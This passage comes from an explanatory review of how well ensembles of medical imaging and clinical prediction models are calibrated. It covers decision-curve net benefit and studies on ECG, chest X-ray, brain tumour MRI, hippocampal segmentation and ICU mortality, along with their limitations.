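At a threshold of 10%, the weight is 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9. Treating all 1,000 patients in the example has a net benefit of 0.12 − 0.88 / 9 = 0.022, and treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. The difference is equivalent to treating 22 more sick patients per 1,000 without treating any healthy ones.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* explains that a model adds clinical value only at thresholds where its net benefit exceeds that of both treating everyone and treating no one.

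Ozek, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, tested an ensemble of three networks with the same architecture. It uses an electrocardiogram, a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity, to find patients whose hearts pump weakly and who need an ultrasound scan. Among 4,092 patients at three sites that had supplied no training data, 8.7% had the condition. The ensemble flagged 81.2% of them and 19.0% of the others. At a threshold of 10%, this gives the following results per 1,000 patients:

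| Strategy | Sick patients referred | Healthy patients referred | Net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer flagged patients | 71 | 173 | 52 |
| Refer everyone | 87 | 913 | −14 |
| Refer no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ozek and colleagues found that the ensemble beat both simple strategies at thresholds from 5% to 16%.

The ensemble's predicted risks were nevertheless far too high, averaging 28.4%. Ozek and colleagues had repeated the rare positive cases during training and given them extra weight, which inflates every predicted risk. Based on their calibration figures, a raw probability of 45%, their cutoff for flagging a patient, corresponds to a real risk of about 10%. A raw probability of 10% corresponds to a real risk of 1–2%, so a doctor who applied a 10% threshold to the raw output would refer far too many patients.

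Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another, reduced the average predicted risk to 8.6% and the Brier score from 0.121 to 0.061 without changing the order of the patients' risks.

### Errors that ECE hides and averaging keeps

Top-class ECE can be low despite a serious error for a rare disease. For the 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 6%, the model's top class is "healthy", with a confidence of 94% and an accuracy of 88%. If the test set has 20,000 patients and the model is right about everyone else's risk, the ECE is (1,000 / 20,000) × 0.06 = 0.3%. This looks like excellent calibration, although the model predicts only half the actual risk for every patient in the group. With more than two classes, such an error may not affect top-class ECE at all, as in the earlier cancer example. The loss of net benefit over the whole test set is also small, at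 0.001, but it is equivalent to 22 treated cases.

In *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model*, Seelaboyina and Khan (2026) trained five architectures to detect 14 findings, such as a collapsed lung, and tested them on 25,596 X-rays from 2,797 patients. They computed ECE from the predicted probability of each finding instead of the top class's probability. They compared the ensemble with a foundation model pretrained on about 520,000 unlabelled chest X-rays. AUROC, in the last column, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random image with the finding than to one without it.

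| Model | Training loss | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five architectures, averaged | Extra weight on positive cases | 0.397 | 0.814 |
| Five architectures, each recalibrated, then averaged | Extra weight on positive cases | 0.013 | 0.813 |
| Five architectures, averaged | Ordinary | 0.013 | 0.817 |
| Foundation model alone | Ordinary | 0.012 | 0.828 |

With the weighted loss, the five members had an average ECE of 0.397, the same as the ensemble's. Averaging preserves the members' mean predicted risk, so it can't correct an overestimate they all share, however different their architectures are. Adding the well-calibrated foundation model as a sixth member reduced the ensemble's ECE only to 0.330.

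With the ordinary loss, averaging did reduce ECE slightly, from an average of 0.020 for the members to 0.013 for the ensemble. This fits *MultiCaRe-Thorax*, another chest X-ray benchmark, which found that hybrid ensembles were better calibrated than single architectures. But Seelaboyina and Khan's foundation model matched the ensemble's ECE and had a higher AUROC, with about a tenth of the parameters.

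### Brain tumours

*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* compared six models on public scans in four classes: glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour and no tumour. It also tested four ways of combining them:

- a plain average
- a weighted average, with weights fitted on validation images
- a majority vote
- stacking, in which a small model learns to combine the outputs.

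After temperature scaling, the six models had ECEs between 0.031 and 0.043 on the 1,600 test images, while the plain average of their predictions had an ECE of 0.019. The 95% interval for the best-calibrated single model, ViT-L/16, was 0.022 to 0.041, so the ensemble's advantage is probably real but modest.

The members were overconfident on the test images. They were 98–99% accurate on the validation images used to fit the temperatures but only about 95% accurate on the test images, so the fitted temperatures, between 0.58 and 0.68, raised their confidence too far. Averaging probably removed some of this excess confidence. If the members had been calibrated, averaging should have made the ensemble underconfident.

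All six models misclassified the same 52 test images, out of the 71 that the most accurate model got wrong. Disagreement between the models can't warn a doctor about those 52 images, but it can help with the others. After setting aside the 10% of images on which it was least confident, the weighted average classified 98.8% of the rest correctly, compared with 97.0–98.5% for the single models.

These results are probably too favourable, since 36% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training data. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) measured how much such overlap can make calibration look better than it is. A ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.032 when no patient appeared in both the training and test data, but 0.003 when images were split without regard to patient. The other three networks had ECEs four to six times as high with separate patients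 as with the split that disregarded them.

The benchmark also includes a decision analysis, in which a scan moves up the reading queue if a model's predicted probability of a tumour reaches a threshold. If 10% of patients have a tumour and the threshold is 10%, the maximum possible net benefit is 0.100, and the five models with tabulated results reached 0.096–0.099. Their differences in ECE hardly affected net benefit because all five models separated tumours from healthy brains almost perfectly. However, nearly all the healthy scans came from one source, so the models may have partly learned to recognise the source.

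### Outlining the hippocampus and brain lesions

Ensemble members can differ in more than architecture. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues, 2026) combined five existing programs that outline the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Three match a scan to hand-labelled reference brains, and two are neural networks. The programs' developers also used different groups of patients, including people with epilepsy and people with dementia.

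To compare all possible groups of three, the researchers treated the share of votes as a probability. Three members can give a voxel (a 3D pixel) zero, one, two or three votes, so the only possible probabilities are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The ensemble is calibrated only if the true frequencies match these values. If 95% of the voxels with three votes belong to the hippocampus, for example, the ensemble still assigns them a probability of 1. Thresholds of 10% and 30% are also equivalent, because both select every voxel with at least one vote.

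The researchers chose a trio that was as accurate as all five programs together and cost much less to run. They then changed the software to save each program's probabilities and averaged these instead of the votes. The table shows the ECEs:

| Scans | Patients | InnerEye | FastSurfer | HippoSeg | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's research dataset | 30 | 0.080 | 0.148 | 0.051 | 0.047 |
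| Hospital patients with epilepsy | 8 | 0.097 | 0.178 | 0.053 | 0.051 |
| Hospital dementia clinic | 21 | 0.063 | 0.161 | 0.054 | 0.048 |

The average was much better calibrated than InnerEye or FastSurfer, but its confidence intervals overlapped with HippoSeg's on all three datasets. The researchers used the research dataset to choose the three models, so the two small hospital datasets are the fairer test.

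Part of the benefit may come from combining models that err in opposite directions. On the research dataset, FastSurfer gave voxels outside the hippocampus an average probability of 0.41 of belonging to it, while HippoSeg gave voxels inside it only about 0.65. Averaging can offset such errors, but copies of a single program would probably all make the same ones.

The reported figures make it hard to tell how large this effect is. Outside the hippocampus, the three programs' average probabilities were 0.15, 0.41 and 0.13, so their combined average should be 0.23 on the same voxels, but the reported figure is 0.10. The researchers therefore seem to have scored each method on a different region, and a region with more easy voxels gives a lower ECE.

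The trio's uncertainty flagged 92% of the bad outlines, but a reviewer would have to check about 35 of every 100 scans to find 15 bad ones. The researchers also set the cutoff for flagging separately for each dataset, using some of its correct outlines.

In an earlier study, *Orthogonal Ensemble Networks for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, Larrazabal, Martínez and colleagues (2021) tried to create variety within one architecture. They trained networks one after another and penalised each new network if its filters (the small patterns a convolutional network detects) resembled those of earlier ones. The penalty is the squared cosine similarity between filters, which is zero if they are perpendicular. They compared these ensembles with ordinary deep ensembles on scans of 37 patients with brain tumours and 15 patients from a white-matter lesion dataset.

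The new ensembles outlined lesions more accurately and had lower Brier scores. The penalty also improved the individual networks, so greater diversity is not the whole explanation.

Larrazabal and colleagues reported Brier scores but not ECE. The scores were below 0.001 over whole scans, where background dominates, but usually above 0.1 over lesion voxels alone. The lesion-only score doesn't measure calibration alone, since a network that marked every voxel as lesion with certainty would get a perfect score.

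### What an average hides

Even networks that differ only in their random seed can disagree sharply about a patient. Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records*, trained 200 such networks to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The networks performed similarly on the test set, with a mean AUROC of 0.862 (standard deviation 0.003) and a mean ECE of 0.016 (standard deviation 0.004). But for some patients, their predicted risks of death differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points.

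The disagreement also affected decisions. Dusenberry and colleagues gave each network its own threshold, chosen to catch 70% of deaths. The networks agreed on the decision for one example patient but were divided on another.

An ensemble's average does not reveal this. Suppose five members predict the risks of two patients:

| Patient | Members' predicted risks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 28%, 29%, 30%, 31%, 32% | 30% |
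| B | 2%, 5%, 30%, 53%, 60% | 30% |

If a doctor must decide now and the average is calibrated, the treatment rule leads to the same decision for both patients, because it depends only on the risk. If the doctor can wait, the spread matters because another test or a second opinion is more likely to change the decision for patient B, whose risk the members disagree on. Dusenberry and colleagues argue that a doctor who sees only the average can't tell when the model is uncertain. An ensemble could show the range of its members' predictions beside the average.

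### Calibration at other hospitals

A model can rank patients equally well at a new hospital and still lose its calibration, because the disease may be more or less common there. In the brain tumour benchmark, 75% of the training images showed a tumour. At a hospital where only 10% of scans show one, a predicted tumour probability of 75% should become 10%, and one of 97% should become about 54%. All the ensemble members learned from the same mix of images, so combining different architectures does not correct for this.

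Ozek and colleagues' recalibration carried over to new sites, but this was an easy test because the new sites belonged to the same three health systems as the training sites, and the condition was almost equally common, at 8.72% against 8.71%.

The brain tumour benchmark has a harder test, on a dataset described as coming from a hospital in Bangladesh. Its true origin is doubtful, because 72% of its 5,941 images were near-duplicates of images in the original public collection. On the 1,675 images that remained after screening, the models differed far more than before:

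| Model or ensemble | Accuracy, original test (%) | Accuracy, new images (%) | ECE, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 95.3 | 95.0 | 0.031 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 95.0 | 93.1 | 0.047 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 95.6 | 93.0 | 0.055 |
| DINOv2-L | 94.8 | 92.7 | 0.056 |
| Swin-V2-S | 94.5 | 86.0 | 0.100 |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 95.4 | 77.6 | 0.205 |
| Plain average | 95.4 | 95.0 | 0.043 |
| Majority vote | 95.4 | 95.0 | 0.050 |
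| Stacking | 95.8 | 92.5 | 0.048 |
| Weighted average | 95.5 | 78.3 | 0.145 |

The plain average's ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.043. This was about half the members' average of 0.082, but ViT-L/16 was better calibrated on its own. Nobody could have predicted this from the validation results, which favoured MedSigLIP-448. The weighted average gave that model 71% of the weight, so it became poorly calibrated too.

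The plain average was probably underconfident on some of the new images. The members' average ECE was 8.2%, so their average confidence was at most 8.2 points above their average accuracy. Averaging raised accuracy by 5.4 points, so the ensemble's overall confidence was at most 2.8 points too high. Its ECE of 4.3% is larger than that, so some of the error must be underconfidence.

Other studies also give mixed results. Roschewitz and colleagues cite work by Kumar and others in which averaging diverse calibrated models improved calibration, but also cite contrary findings by Wu and Gales. *Deep learning-based in-hospital mortality prediction using long-term sequential data in ICU patients* tested several models, including a stacked ensemble, on two outside datasets and found some miscalibration. It advises hospitals to check models on their own patients before using them. In *Comparison of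 machine learning methods for prediction of venous thromboembolism*, a study of predicting blood clots in hospital patients, an ensemble and a deep neural network were less well calibrated than logistic regression and two methods based on decision trees.

The brain tumour, hippocampus and chest X-ray studies did not include deep ensembles, so they can't show whether combining different architectures or programs improved calibration more than training one architecture several times would have. Wang and Blaschko's small abdominal MRI study did include a deep ensemble. Seelaboyina and Khan used only one dataset, with labels taken from radiology reports. The decision analyses for heart disease and brain tumours are retrospective, so they don't show whether doctors would act on the probabilities or whether doing so would help patients.
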